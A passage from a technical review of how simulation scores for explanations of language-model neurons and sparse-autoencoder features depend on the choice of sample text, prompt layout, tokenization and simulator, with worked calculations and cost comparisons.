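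When a sample contains several firings, the strongest can largely determine the score. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token, 1 on another and 0 on the other 318. A simulator that predicts activity only on the strong token scores 0.995, while one that predicts it only on the weak token scores 0.10, even though each finds one of the two active tokens. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a random sample includes a very strong activation.

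Cunningham and colleagues expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation because such samples usually miss the few strongest activations. They add that the underestimate is probably worse for SAE features than for the neurons and other directions in their comparison, because SAE features fire less often.

The rare features in the table above had the opposite error, scoring too high at 0.47 instead of 0.09. Their activations were all equally strong, so a small sample could not miss the strongest ones, but it left out nearly all the false alarms, which raised the score. Both errors occur with real features. A small random sample is more likely to give too low a score when the simulator has trouble with weak activations, and too high a score when the simulator's main fault is predicting activity too often.

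### "Random" excerpts in which the feature must fire

Cunningham and colleagues require the activation to vary in every random excerpt. This also prevents silent samples, because an SAE feature's activation can vary only if the feature fires somewhere in the excerpt. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, independently of other tokens, only 0.6 per cent of excerpts qualify. The firing rate in the random half of the sample is then at least 1 in 64, more than 150 times the rate in ordinary text. With the hit and false-alarm rates used above, this higher firing rate alone would raise the random-only score from 0.09 to 0.72.

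Cunningham's 2023 post suggests that the rule can also lower the top-and-random score, because random excerpts are harder to tell apart from the top excerpts when they share a theme.

The suggestion came from an experiment with the offset b that an SAE adds before the ReLU. The offset is almost always negative, so it sets weak activations to zero. When Cunningham removed it, the explanations became almost useless for predicting variation within random excerpts. Cunningham inferred that the offset has two competing effects on the score. It removes noise, which makes the feature easier to predict within an excerpt. But it also keeps the feature at zero in most text, so the random excerpts that still qualify are closer in theme to the top excerpts.

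The earlier "lawyer" calculation shows how large the second effect could be. In it, the simulator raised false alarms on 20 per cent of silent tokens in top excerpts and 0.1 per cent in random ones, and an even mix of the two scored 0.65. If the random excerpts must contain a firing and, being about the law, have the same 20 per cent false-alarm rate, the score falls to 0.49. The near misses cause this drop, not the extra firings, because with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in both kinds of text, the rule only raises the score from 0.89 to 0.90.

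Themed excerpts can usefully test whether an explanation is precise enough to separate "lawyer" from "judge", but the rule does not apply this harder test equally. A neuron or direction without a cut-off at zero has some activation on almost every token, so nearly every excerpt qualifies and its random text is random, while an SAE feature gets text chosen for its subject. A difference between their scores may therefore come partly from the excerpts, even when the researcher uses the same protocol, explainer and simulator for both.

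## Studies that scored the same features on different text

In 2023, Bills and colleagues, the first team to use simulation scores, also made the first comparison between samples. They scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on five random excerpts, and also on a mix of five random and five top excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as generally low and even lower in later layers, but the top-and-random scores as more encouraging.

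*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, gives the average score as 0.15. Chen calculated a similar average, 0.160, for 400 of the released neurons. Their scoring excerpts include the top ones, so 0.15 is presumably the average score on top and random excerpts combined. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.33 per cent of the total, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly.

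The choice of text also affects the explanation itself. In OpenAI's tests, explanations scored best when GPT-4 wrote them from only the strongest examples, and adding tokens with lower activations reduced the score. If those tests used top-and-random scoring, this result would be expected, because half of the scoring excerpts would resemble those used to write the explanation. It would not show that strong examples give the best account of a neuron's behaviour in ordinary text.

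### Directions optimised for the score

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction in one layer's activations, had GPT-4 explain it, and simulated its activations from the explanation. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them. Repeating these steps in layer 10 produced directions with an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of the neurons scored by the original method, so roughly 4,600 neurons scored higher.

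A large increase is unsurprising because the optimisation changes the direction to suit the explanation. The top-and-random score also does not show what kind of match the procedure found. If the simulator predicts high activations throughout the top excerpts and low ones elsewhere, the procedure can raise the score by finding a direction whose activations are higher overall in the top excerpts, even if they do not follow the predictions from token to token. Scoring the same directions on only random or only top excerpts would help to distinguish this from a token-by-token match.

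### A ranking that changed in Pythia-70M

In Cunningham's 2023 post, the choice of text changed which method scored best. The post compared how easily SAE features and other ways of dividing up activations can be explained in Pythia-70M, a small open model. One alternative was the neuron basis, which treats each coordinate of the activation vector as a feature. The others were random directions, the directions of greatest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA), and directions chosen to make the distribution of their activations as far from a bell curve as possible (independent component analysis, or ICA).

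GPT-4 explained 40 to 150 features from each method, and GPT-3.5 simulated each feature on the usual five top and five random excerpts. Cunningham computed the correlation over all ten excerpts, over the top five alone, and over the random five alone. The three scores therefore use the same explanations and predictions and differ only in which tokens they include.

The scored features were the first in each method's list. That order is arbitrary for SAE features and the neuron basis, but PCA lists its directions by how much variance they capture. In one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that contain its neurons, Cunningham found that only about the first 30 of 2,048 PCA directions were highly interpretable. Those 30 would make up three quarters of the first 40 directions but a fifth of the first 150, so PCA's average score depends on how many directions the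 researcher scores.

In the MLP, SAE features had higher top-and-random scores than the neuron basis and random directions. The currency feature from earlier scored 0.38 with its narrow explanation about the dollar sign. Cunningham also tested whether SAE features score higher because of their negative offset. Adding a similar offset to random directions did not noticeably change their top-and-random scores, and SAE features still scored higher than the neuron basis when their own offset was removed.

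In the residual stream at layer 2, by contrast, SAE features scored no higher than the neuron basis on top-and-random text, and the neuron basis scored higher than random directions. This was odd because a model can store information along any direction in the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. When Cunningham scored the top and random excerpts separately, SAE features scored higher than every alternative on both.

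### How the pooled score hid the difference

Cunningham traced the reversal to the ranking of excerpts by average activation. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage, and a few of them do so in text that is mostly numbers.

GPT-4 receives five such passages and writes an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". From this, GPT-3.5 can predict high activations throughout the other numeric passages and low ones in the random excerpts. These predictions match each excerpt's overall activation level, so the pooled correlation is high. But the explanation doesn't explain why the activation rises on one number and falls on the next. When the sample contains only numeric passages, these smaller changes make up most of the variation, and the score drops sharply.

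A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a coordinate averages 5 in top excerpts and 0 in random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each excerpt. The simulator predicts both averages almost exactly, but the tiny fluctuations in its predictions are unrelated to the real ones. Suppose also that an SAE feature is either on or off, and fires on one token in 10 in its top excerpts and one in 64 in its random ones. For this feature, the simulator has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 in both sets of excerpts.

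| Feature | Top-only | Random-only | Top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with a steady level | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| SAE feature that spikes | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The coordinate has the higher pooled score, although the simulator cannot predict anything about it within an excerpt. In this way, SAE features could score higher on both halves of Cunningham's sample but not on the full sample.

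Cunningham supported the explanation with plots of individual coordinates. Many coordinates had high correlations over the ten excerpts but low or zero correlations within single excerpts, which is direct evidence that the mechanism operates in this model. The evidence does not establish how much the mechanism contributed to each method's average, because the top-only and random-only scores are each pooled over five excerpts, and differences in level among those five can still raise them.

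In this reversal, the top-only result is more convincing than the random-only result. Requiring activation to vary in every random excerpt raises the firing rate of SAE features but hardly affects coordinates, so it could have inflated the SAE features' random-only scores.

Cunningham also took only one excerpt from each document, because several top excerpts from the same document can create strong but spurious correlations, especially in top-and-random scoring. For instance, five passages from a single telephone directory would differ from random text in many ways, so almost any description of the directory would distinguish the passages from the random text.

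SAE features that several separately trained SAEs had found in almost identical form scored higher than the neuron basis even on top-and-random text. Their explanations included the indefinite article "a" and "as" in comparisons. Cunningham suggested that such features might just be common and have simple meanings. Common features also fire more often in a small random sample, so some of their advantage could come from better measurement.

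### The scores in the later paper

A few months later, Cunningham and colleagues made top-and-random scores the main result of their paper on Pythia models, despite the problem the post had identified. They did so because, as noted earlier, they thought 640 random tokens were too few. They included the random-only scores in an appendix, as a check on whether mixing large and small activations had made the task too easy.

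The paper's main comparison covers 150 features from each method in each layer of the residual stream. On top-and-random text, SAE features scored well above all the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA matched them in layer 4, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Every method scored much lower on random-only text, but SAE features still scored highest, most clearly in the early layers.

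The paper also lists the first five features of one SAE in layer 1, with their top-and-random scores:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

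These five average 0.31 and range from below zero to almost 0.6. The highest-scoring explanation joins two unrelated things, a digit and personal names. An explanation can therefore score relatively well even when its feature has more than one meaning.

In the post, the neuron basis (the coordinates of the residual stream) scored higher than random directions, but in the paper Cunningham and colleagues found it no more interpretable than random directions. The scoring sample doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the main results in both use five top and five random excerpts. Unlike the post, the paper replaces negative activations with zeros, both for the coordinates and for random directions. This could matter because it removes part of the variation from any direction that is often negative. The SAEs were also trained differently. Without a rerun that changes one of these at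 a time, it isn't possible to tell whether any of them explains why SAE features and the neuron basis tied in the post but not in the paper.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic chose text differently in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on those neurons' activations. They were concerned that a neuron can appear to have one meaning in its top examples but several once weaker activations are included. They therefore divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

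For each feature, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote an explanation from 49 examples and then predicted activations on up to 60 others. Each scoring example had nine tokens, so Claude 2 made up to 540 predictions per feature.

| Source of the scoring examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Top activation interval | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 |
| Completely random text | 10 |
| Top-activating tokens placed in other contexts | 20 |

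Each of the lower intervals contributes the same number of examples, although weak activations are much more common than strong ones in ordinary text. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations will therefore lose points on the middle of the range. The feature also fires much more often in this sample than in ordinary text. If each of the 30 examples from the intervals contains at least one active token, the feature fires on at least 5.6 per cent of the sample, while Bricken and colleagues put typical firing rates in ordinary text at between one in a thousand and one in a million.

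The 20 examples in other contexts directly test whether an explanation is too broad. One of the SAE's features fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, so its examples would include "the" in unrelated writing. A simulator given the explanation "the word 'the'" would wrongly predict that the feature fires there. Other uses of "stop" would similarly test explanations of the earlier "stop" feature.

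Bricken and colleagues also replaced the Pearson correlation with Spearman's rank correlation, which converts each value to its rank, with tied values sharing an average rank, and then correlates the ranks. This reduces the influence of a few very strong activations. In the earlier sample of 320 tokens with one strong and one weak activation, finding only the strong one gave a Pearson score of 0.995 and finding only the weak one gave 0.10. The corresponding Spearman scores are 0.71 and 0.70.

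The change made little difference. The team also calculated Pearson correlations for comparison with OpenAI's work and found almost identical distributions and conclusions. This may be because examples spread evenly over the activation range already give weak and moderate activations plenty of influence. When Claude predicted the same value on every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of zero.

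### Features, neurons and a scrambled model

Claude predicted the activations of SAE features considerably better than those of neurons. Features also scored higher in a human check based on the same principle. One of the paper's authors rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for intervals from features and 0 for those from neurons, where a zero meant that he could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

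In a further test, Claude used the explanation to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, while guessing would give 50 per cent. This supports the difference between features and neurons without relying on sampled text, because the test concerns their effect on the output.

The scores were less reliable in a comparison with a scrambled model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the language model, which destroys what the model had learned, and trained another SAE on the result. Features from the scrambled model had a higher median simulation score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on a single token wherever it appeared, which makes them trivial to explain and predict. Among the features that did not respond to just one token, those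 from the real model scored higher.

The sample may have added to the scrambled model's lead. If a feature fires on one word in every context, the 20 examples of that word in other contexts are easy, because the simulator correctly predicts activity. For a feature that depends on context, the same examples are the hardest part of the test. A design that exposes overly broad explanations well can therefore also give simpler features higher scores.

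### What happened when the team weighted the sample

Bricken and colleagues knew that their sample contained far too many activations and tried to correct for this with a weighting they called importance scoring. They gave every token in a random example a weight of 1. They weighted tokens from an activation interval by the feature's firing rate multiplied by the share of its non-zero activations that fall in that interval, and gave the examples in other contexts the weight of the top interval. For a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, an interval with a tenth of its activations would have a weight of 0.0001.

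Many SAE features then scored close to zero, while neurons lost less, because the weighted score depends on very little text. For a feature that fires at most once in a thousand tokens, the 90 tokens in the ten random examples carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight, and the other 450 predictions hardly affect the score. Bricken and colleagues objected that the weighting heavily penalises even a small false-alarm rate and favours explanations that describe what a feature does not respond to. They used the unweighted scores for their main results.

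They attributed the smaller effect on neurons to how often neurons fire. In the random examples, an average of 88 per cent of the true activations were zero for SAE features, compared with 54 per cent for neurons. The 88 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the stated firing rates, because a feature that fires on at most one in a thousand tokens should be zero on at least 99.9 per cent of random tokens. Either the scored features fired much more often than that, or the "random" examples were not sampled at random from ordinary text.

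For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could use a very large sample because a simple rule could replace the language model. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. The rule's output had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation over 40 million tokens, although only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were Arabic. A rule can therefore correlate strongly with a rare feature on ordinary text. But the team chose such features partly because they are easy to define, and could not have written a similar rule for, say, text about fantasy games.

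### Three samples for the same models

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, scored the same neurons on OpenAI's two samples and on an imitation of Anthropic's. They were testing whether neurons are easier to explain in CRATE, a language model with sparse coding built into its layers, than in GPT-2 models with the same number of layers. Mistral-7B wrote the explanations, and Llama 2 7B simulated the activations.

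The average scores below are for CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.089 | 0.101 / 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.081 / 0.042 | 0.070 / 0.020 | 0.114 / 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.091 / 0.036 | 0.084 / 0.014 | 0.112 / 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.080 / 0.054 | 0.064 / 0.031 | 0.104 / 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.068 / 0.063 | 0.051 / 0.027 | 0.089 / 0.087 |

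At each size, the same model scores higher on all three samples, but the margin varies widely. In their abstract, Bai and Ma report a relative improvement of up to 103 per cent, which is the random-only result for six layers. For the same two models, the improvement is 47 per cent on top-and-random text and 22 per cent on the Anthropic-style sample. With twelve layers, it is 92 per cent on random text and no more than 7 per cent on either of the others.

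Bai and Ma interpret the larger random-only gap as a sign that CRATE's neurons avoid firing on irrelevant text. But the gap could reflect how often the neurons fire as well as how well the explanations fit them. They note in an appendix that the CRATE activations they measured are denser than GPT-2's, and a neuron that fires more often loses less of its score on random text, even with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

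The choice of sample mattered more when Bai and Ma trained SAEs on both models. On the Anthropic-style sample, SAE features scored higher than the original neurons by 34.8 points for CRATE and 38.1 for GPT-2 (100 points is a correlation of 1). On top-and-random text, GPT-2's SAE features were only 6.5 points ahead, and CRATE's were 10.2 points behind. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to train an SAE on CRATE, depending on the sample. The 10.2-point gap is puzzling because CRATE's neurons averaged at most 9.1 points on this sample at any model size, so it is safer to rely on the change of sign than on the size of the gap.

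Bai and Ma attribute the difference to sparsity and excerpt length. After SAE training, nearly 99 per cent of activations are zero, and the Anthropic-style excerpts are eight tokens long instead of 64. One firing in an eight-token excerpt gives a firing rate of 12.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent in a 64-token one. With the hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.01 used earlier, the higher firing rate alone raises the score from 0.72 to 0.90. A short excerpt also has fewer tokens on which the simulator could predict a firing.

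Where Anthropic's sample included top-activating tokens in other contexts, Bai and Ma used top excerpts cut down to three tokens. These fragments remove most of the context without supplying a different one, so they are a weaker test of an explanation like "the word 'the'".

### Few features and a single simulator

Most of these comparisons use small samples of both features and text. The five scores that Cunningham and colleagues list have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If that spread is typical, the 95 per cent margin on an average is about ±0.09 with 40 features and ±0.045 with 150. Two methods that appear tied with 40 features each could easily differ by 0.1. Averages can also look stable while individual scores change, as van der Ben and colleagues found in 2026 when they redrew the example text and the ranking of features changed almost completely.

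Each study's main results also come from one simulator, and a different one can change the outcome. Bai and Ma repeated part of their top-and-random test with Llama 2 70B in place of the 7B model. Among the two-layer models, CRATE scored 0.078 and GPT-2 scored 0.044 with the 7B simulator, compared with 0.073 and 0.071 with the 70B simulator. Bai and Ma concluded that the choice of simulator does not affect the essential comparison, but the two-layer models scored almost the same with the larger simulator.

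A weak simulator also makes Cunningham's residual-stream result harder to interpret. A near-zero score within numeric passages could mean that the explanation is too vague, or that the explanation is good but GPT-3.5 could not use it to tell which numbers matter. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes fail to find patterns that depend on the next or previous token, so the explainer may also have missed a real pattern.

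Nobody knows the correct explanation of these coordinates. If one of them tracks whether a passage is mostly numbers, and its smaller movements are noise, then "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is a good explanation and the top-only score is too low. If the smaller movements carry information that the model uses, the top-and-random score is too high. Cunningham preferred the separate scores because the aim was to understand how the model processes information within a sequence, but also considered the passage-level features worth studying. Deciding between these readings requires features whose correct explanation is known in advance.

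## Predicting all tokens at once or one at a time

The way a researcher queries the simulator can also affect the score. OpenAI's released code includes one procedure that sends a separate prompt for each token and another that gets predictions for a whole excerpt from a single prompt. Both turn the simulator's probabilities into an average, but they lay out the text differently and differ greatly in cost.

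### One prompt per token

In the one-at-a-time mode, one of the worked examples from other neurons shows a single-token prediction. The prompt ends with the explanation, the excerpt up to and including the token in question, and then that token again by itself. The simulator completes the prompt with a number.

Each prompt ends with the token whose activation is being predicted, so the prompt for "went" in "the lawyer went to the court" contains only "the lawyer went". The code sends the prompts in parallel, but a 64-token excerpt still needs 64 prompts, and ten such excerpts need 640. For each prompt, the code requests one output token and the probabilities of the fifteen most likely candidates for that token.

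### One prompt for the whole excerpt

The all-at-once mode needs one prompt per excerpt. The prompt lists each token on its own line, followed by a tab and the word "unknown" where the activation would go. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next at every position in its prompt. After "lawyer" and the tab, for example, the simulator gives some probability to 0, 1, 2 and so on, even though the next word in the prompt is "unknown". The code reads those probabilities without having the simulator generate any text.

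Predicting all tokens at once works only if a number is plausible at every position. The activations in the worked examples therefore start as "unknown" and switch to numbers partway through. In the first example, the switch comes after ten tokens in one text and three in the other. A comment in the code calls this a cheat, because it means a number is always a plausible next entry.

### From probabilities to a prediction

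In both modes, the code keeps only the candidates from 0 to 10, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the average. Suppose the simulator gives these probabilities after "lawyer":

| Candidate | Probability | Share among the numbers | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | | |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

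The prediction is 3.3, and the 60 per cent on "unknown" has no effect on it.

The list of fifteen candidates can distort this average. The eleven numbers and "unknown" need only twelve places, but other strings can take some of those places. If "unknown" has a probability of 0.98, 0 has 0.0095 and 10 has 0.0005, the prediction is 0.5 as long as 10 is on the list. If thirteen other strings are slightly more likely than 10, then 10 drops off the list and the prediction becomes 0. The code also returns 0 if no number is on the list. Such small differences matter most when a feature fires on only one or two tokens in the sample.

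The calculation also depends on 10 being a single token in the simulator's vocabulary. If the vocabulary splits 10 into 1 and 0, the probability of 10 counts toward the prediction 1 instead, and some of the strongest predictions become weak ones.

EleutherAI avoided this problem in a later experiment on Gemma 2 9B by using a scale from 0 to 9. A language model predicted how strongly an SAE feature activates on the last token of a text. The most likely numbers and the weighted averages had very similar distributions, which suggests that averaging may add little. But the experiment included only features that were active on the token, so it didn't test averaging on inactive features, where an average can distinguish slight doubt from near certainty. The averages correlated with the activations at only 0.16 to 0.21. Including inactive features would probably have raised these correlations, because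 correctly distinguishing active from inactive features could then have improved the score.

### What the prompt implies about firing rates

The reminder that most activations will be 0 should reduce false alarms, but it is worded the same for a neuron that fires on half of all tokens and an SAE feature that fires on one in 100,000. The worked examples suggest a much higher firing rate than the SAE feature's. In the original set, with explanations such as "phrases related to community", activations are positive on 21 of 146 tokens (14 per cent). That rate is closer to the rate in a feature's top excerpts than to the rate in ordinary text, and it could encourage false alarms in random excerpts.

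EleutherAI used its own prompt to ask Llama 3.1 8B whether features were active on the last token of a text. With explanations based on examples from the whole activation range, the model identified 42 per cent of the active features and wrongly marked about 10 per cent of the inactive ones as active. This false-alarm rate is ten times the rate in most of the earlier calculations. The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 50 are active on a token, so the model would produce about 13,000 false alarms per token.

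With these rates, the on/off formula gives a score of 0.35 for a feature that fires on one token in five and 0.02 for a feature that fires on one token in 2,600, the average for this SAE. These scores are rough because EleutherAI's rates are averages over many features, and a single feature's rates may be very different.

### What each prompt lets the simulator use

In both of OpenAI's modes, a prediction depends only on the token and the text before it. The one-at-a-time code cuts off the rest of the excerpt, while the all-at-once mode relies on the simulator processing text from left to right. The subject model's activations also depend only on the token and the text before it. Neither mode gives the simulator its earlier predictions as input.

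The two prompts differ mainly in layout. The one-at-a-time prompt contains ordinary running text, whereas the all-at-once prompt lists each token on its own line, followed by "unknown". In one of OpenAI's worked examples, "saccharine" is split across three lines as "sac", "char" and "ine". Language models learn mostly from running text, so they may find the list harder to interpret, especially when an explanation concerns phrases or context.

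The two modes also use different worked examples by default. The one-at-a-time code does not accept the original set and uses a newer one. The first example in the newer set is a passage of about 75 tokens with a single strong activation, on "seminal". Switching modes without changing the other settings therefore also changes the examples and the firing rate they imply.

### Tokens that receive a dummy zero

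The all-at-once mode also depends on how the simulator tokenizes the list. If the simulator splits one of the subject model's tokens into several pieces, the code can usually rejoin them. But it cannot recover a token that merges with the line break ending the previous entry, which can easily happen when the token is itself a line break. The code then inserts a prediction of 0 for that token.

A tab token can cause a similar problem by merging with the tab that separates it from "unknown". The code's comments list both faults as things to fix.

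Suppose a feature fires on ten of 640 tokens, and five of those ten are line breaks that receive a dummy zero. An otherwise perfect simulator would score 0.70 instead of 1. If the feature fired only on such line breaks, every prediction would be 0 and the score would be undefined. Program code, poems and lists contain many line breaks, so the fault is more likely to affect features that respond to these kinds of text, particularly in their top excerpts. The one-at-a-time mode avoids the fault because it reads the probabilities only at the end of each prompt.

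### How much the mode changes the score

Direct measurements of the difference between the two modes are hard to find. Chen describes predicting all tokens at once as the original procedure, and OpenAI's release does not include matching scores for one-at-a-time prediction. A fair test would use the same simulator, explanations, excerpts and worked examples in both modes.

The closest evidence is Chen's comparison of two different simulators on 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 8B, run in the all-at-once mode, scored 0.194. Jev, which answers a separate question about each token and so works more like the one-at-a-time mode, scored 0.331. Both scored below 0.02 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features, so both were using the explanations. But the gap between them cannot be attributed to the mode, because the models are very different.

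Changing the simulator while still predicting all tokens at once can have a smaller effect. On the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4 averaged 0.160 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.125. Llama scored higher on 182 of them, and the test did not show a clear difference between the two models.

Jev normally gets the whole excerpt, including the text after the token. When Chen removed the later text for 100 neurons, the average score fell only from 0.185 to 0.182. Later text could matter more for features that depend on ambiguous words.

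### Simulators that write out their predictions

The all-at-once mode needs probabilities for tokens in the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues point out that providers of the leading closed models do not supply them. The one-at-a-time mode needs probabilities only for a generated token, but some providers withhold those too. OpenAI later added a simulator that needs no probabilities because it writes its predictions as text.

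In the first version, the simulator receives an excerpt's tokens with blank activations and copies out the list with a whole number beside each token. A later version uses JSON, a structured text format. According to a comment in the code, JSON makes the simulator more likely to reproduce the tokens correctly. This version also accepts decimals and drops the reminder that most activations will be 0.

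A simulator that writes its predictions processes the whole excerpt before making the first one. Given "the bank had flooded", it can infer that "bank" probably means a riverbank and predict 0 for a feature about finance. The subject model has not reached "flooded" when it processes "bank", so the feature may well fire there. Perhaps more often, the later text helps by revealing the excerpt's topic before the first prediction. This could help the simulator predict the excerpt's average activation, and so raise the part of a pooled score that comes from differences between excerpts.

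The simulator can also use its own earlier answers. If it predicts an activation of 8 for one number in a list, it may predict 8 for the next. This helps the score of a feature that stays active throughout a passage but hurts the score of one that spikes. OpenAI's code always takes the most likely output, so a token with a 45 per cent chance of strong activity can receive the same 0 as a token with almost no chance.

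Formatting errors affect top and random excerpts differently. If the output has the wrong number of entries, OpenAI's code predicts 0 for the whole excerpt. This is correct for a random excerpt where the feature doesn't fire, and it removes any false alarms there, but in a top excerpt it removes every hit. Suppose a feature fires on 20% of the tokens in each of five top excerpts and never in five random ones, and the simulator is perfect apart from one formatting error. The score is still 1 if the error occurs in a random excerpt, but falls to 0.88 if it occurs in a top one.

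EleutherAI's version used a tool that allows only valid JSON as output, which prevents malformed answers but slows the simulator down. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash return a list of numbers between 0 and 10. They describe the predictions as token-level, but in their prompt they supply "multiple pieces of text" and ask how strongly the feature would activate on each. If a piece is a whole excerpt, the score can measure only differences between excerpts, not whether the explanation identifies the right tokens.

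### A simulator trained for the task

Choi and colleagues wanted to score many candidate descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and found even the all-at-once mode too slow. That mode needs a large simulator to do the task from a prompt alone, and the tabs and "unknown" entries make the prompt long. They therefore trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token, given only the description and the running text, without worked examples. This method combines the natural layout of the one-at-a-time mode with the single pass of the all-at-once mode.

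The team trained the simulator in two stages. They first trained a simulator on excerpts and their true activations, paired with randomly chosen descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, many of which were presumably poor. They then used that simulator to rank the descriptions for a new set of 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on the top-ranked description for each neuron. Transluce, which published this work, has also publicly released a fine-tuned simulator that likewise predicts an activation for each token from an explanation.

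The fine-tuned simulator gave much higher scores than a prompted one. On the same 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the fine-tuned 8B model and 0.38 with a 70B Llama model using OpenAI's prompting method. Descriptions by a human expert averaged 0.55 and 0.34, respectively. Both simulators gave the automated descriptions higher scores on average, but scores differed far more between simulators than between description writers.

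Some of the increase probably reflects better predictions, since the model was fine-tuned on the task. Selection may also have raised the scores, because the team used this simulator to choose the best of 25 automated descriptions, and the human expert could revise descriptions to improve their scores. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator associations between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise, so a high score may not mean the description is useful to people.

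The training text is also a problem because it came from the same mix as the scoring text, which was mostly top excerpts. A simulator trained on that mix learns to predict activity far more often than it occurs in ordinary text. It could score well on similar samples and still produce many false alarms on random excerpts. Scoring random excerpts separately would show whether it does.

### What simulation costs

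In 2024, EleutherAI measured the tokens and time needed to simulate a feature on five examples, with a version of Llama 3 70B writing its predictions as JSON. Simulation took about 24,000 prompt tokens, 1,600 output tokens and 74 seconds. Detection, in which the model predicts only whether a whole excerpt activates the feature, took a fixed prompt of 725 tokens plus about 53 for the five examples, 12 output tokens and 4 seconds. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection.

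Paulo and colleagues later estimated the costs for 100 contexts per feature. The prices are for 100,000 features.

| Method | Prompt tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Price with Llama 70B | Price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
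| Simulation, "token by token" | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The $31,500 price is hypothetical, because Claude does not provide the prompt probabilities that the all-at-once mode requires. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama on average, while the two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores. They therefore suggest comparing simulation by Claude with fuzzing by Llama. In that comparison, simulation costs more than 300 times as much.

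The "token by token" row does not fit OpenAI's one-at-a-time mode. If each context has 32 tokens, like those Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer, 100 contexts need 3,200 one-token answers, far fewer than the row's 46,700 output tokens. The row averages about 5,000 prompt tokens and 467 output tokens per context, which looks more like a simulator that writes out a list for each context. EleutherAI's JSON simulator used a similar number of prompt tokens, 4,800 per example.

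OpenAI's one-at-a-time mode would need even more prompt tokens. In the all-at-once row, about 875 of the 1,049 prompt tokens per context are the same every time. Repeating that many fixed tokens in 3,200 separate prompts would take 2.8 million tokens per feature, although providers can cache repeated text and may charge less for it.

These costs encourage researchers to use few excerpts and to choose ones in which the feature fires. EleutherAI's price for a million features was $4,700, using GPT-4o mini and five examples per feature. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, it takes 469 random excerpts to make a firing likely. Using that many for each of a million features would cost about $440,000 at the same price per example. Paulo and colleagues say that oversampling top excerpts reduces variance cheaply but introduces bias.

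Choi and colleagues used the savings from cheaper simulation to compare more descriptions, and kept only five random excerpts in each sample. They spent $5,174 simulating all 458,752 neurons, treating positive and negative activations separately. With 25 descriptions and 25 excerpts in each case, that is roughly 0.9 cents per thousand simulated excerpts, compared with 36 cents in Paulo and colleagues' all-at-once estimate for Llama. The same budget would have paid for scoring one description on 625 excerpts, or about 40,000 tokens, in each case.

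## Tests in which the right explanation is known

With real features, nobody knows what the best possible explanation would have scored. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing units whose correct explanation they knew. They checked whether the score fell when they damaged the explanation, and whether correct explanations scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation did well in both tests when they computed it over a whole dataset, but badly when they computed it over a top-and-random sample.

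### Labels in place of a simulator

Most of the units in these tests respond to images, and the dataset labels each image 1 if it contains the concept named in the explanation and 0 if not. These labels replace the simulator's predictions, and the score is their correlation with the unit's activations.

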